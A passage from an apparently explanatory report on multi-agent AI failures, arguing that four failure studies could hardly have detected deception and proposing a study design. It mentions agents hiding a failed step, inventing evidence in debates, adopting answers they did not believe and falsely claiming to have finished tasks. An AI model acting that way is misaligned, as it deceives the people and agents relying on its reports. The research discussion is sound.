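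No agent in the experiment was lying, but a hospital that suspects deception also needs a source the problem hasn't affected. Asking the supplier's agent again may fix a network fault, but if the agent is lying, it can repeat the lie.

### Why these studies could hardly have found deception

None of the four studies of failures has a category for deception. This is only weak evidence that deception is rare, because the agents in the debates and the fault experiment worked for the same people on a shared task, and so had less reason to deceive each other. An agent with a shared goal may still hide a step that it failed to complete, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' office tasks. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures once agents belong to different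 organisations.

If an agent had lied, Pitre and colleagues would probably have recorded the lie as something else. They found weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence in 567 of the failed debates. This group would include both agents that knowingly invented a fact and agents that misremembered one. In 1,053 debates, agents agreed because others did or took agreement as evidence in itself. Some may have been persuaded, while others may have adopted an answer they didn't believe, and their messages could look the same.

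Cemri and colleagues' category for withheld information could likewise include both deliberate concealment and a failure to see that another agent needed the information. If someone reporting a software problem said that an agent had falsely claimed to have finished a task, Rehman and colleagues would probably have classified this as incorrect output. Zhou and colleagues introduced the faults themselves by altering messages, so they knew that the faults did not come from a dishonest sender.

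To find out how often deception causes such failures, researchers would need to study agents that work for different organisations and record what each agent knew when it sent a message. They could then rerun each case in which an agent broke an agreement, this time removing what the agent stood to gain by breaking it.
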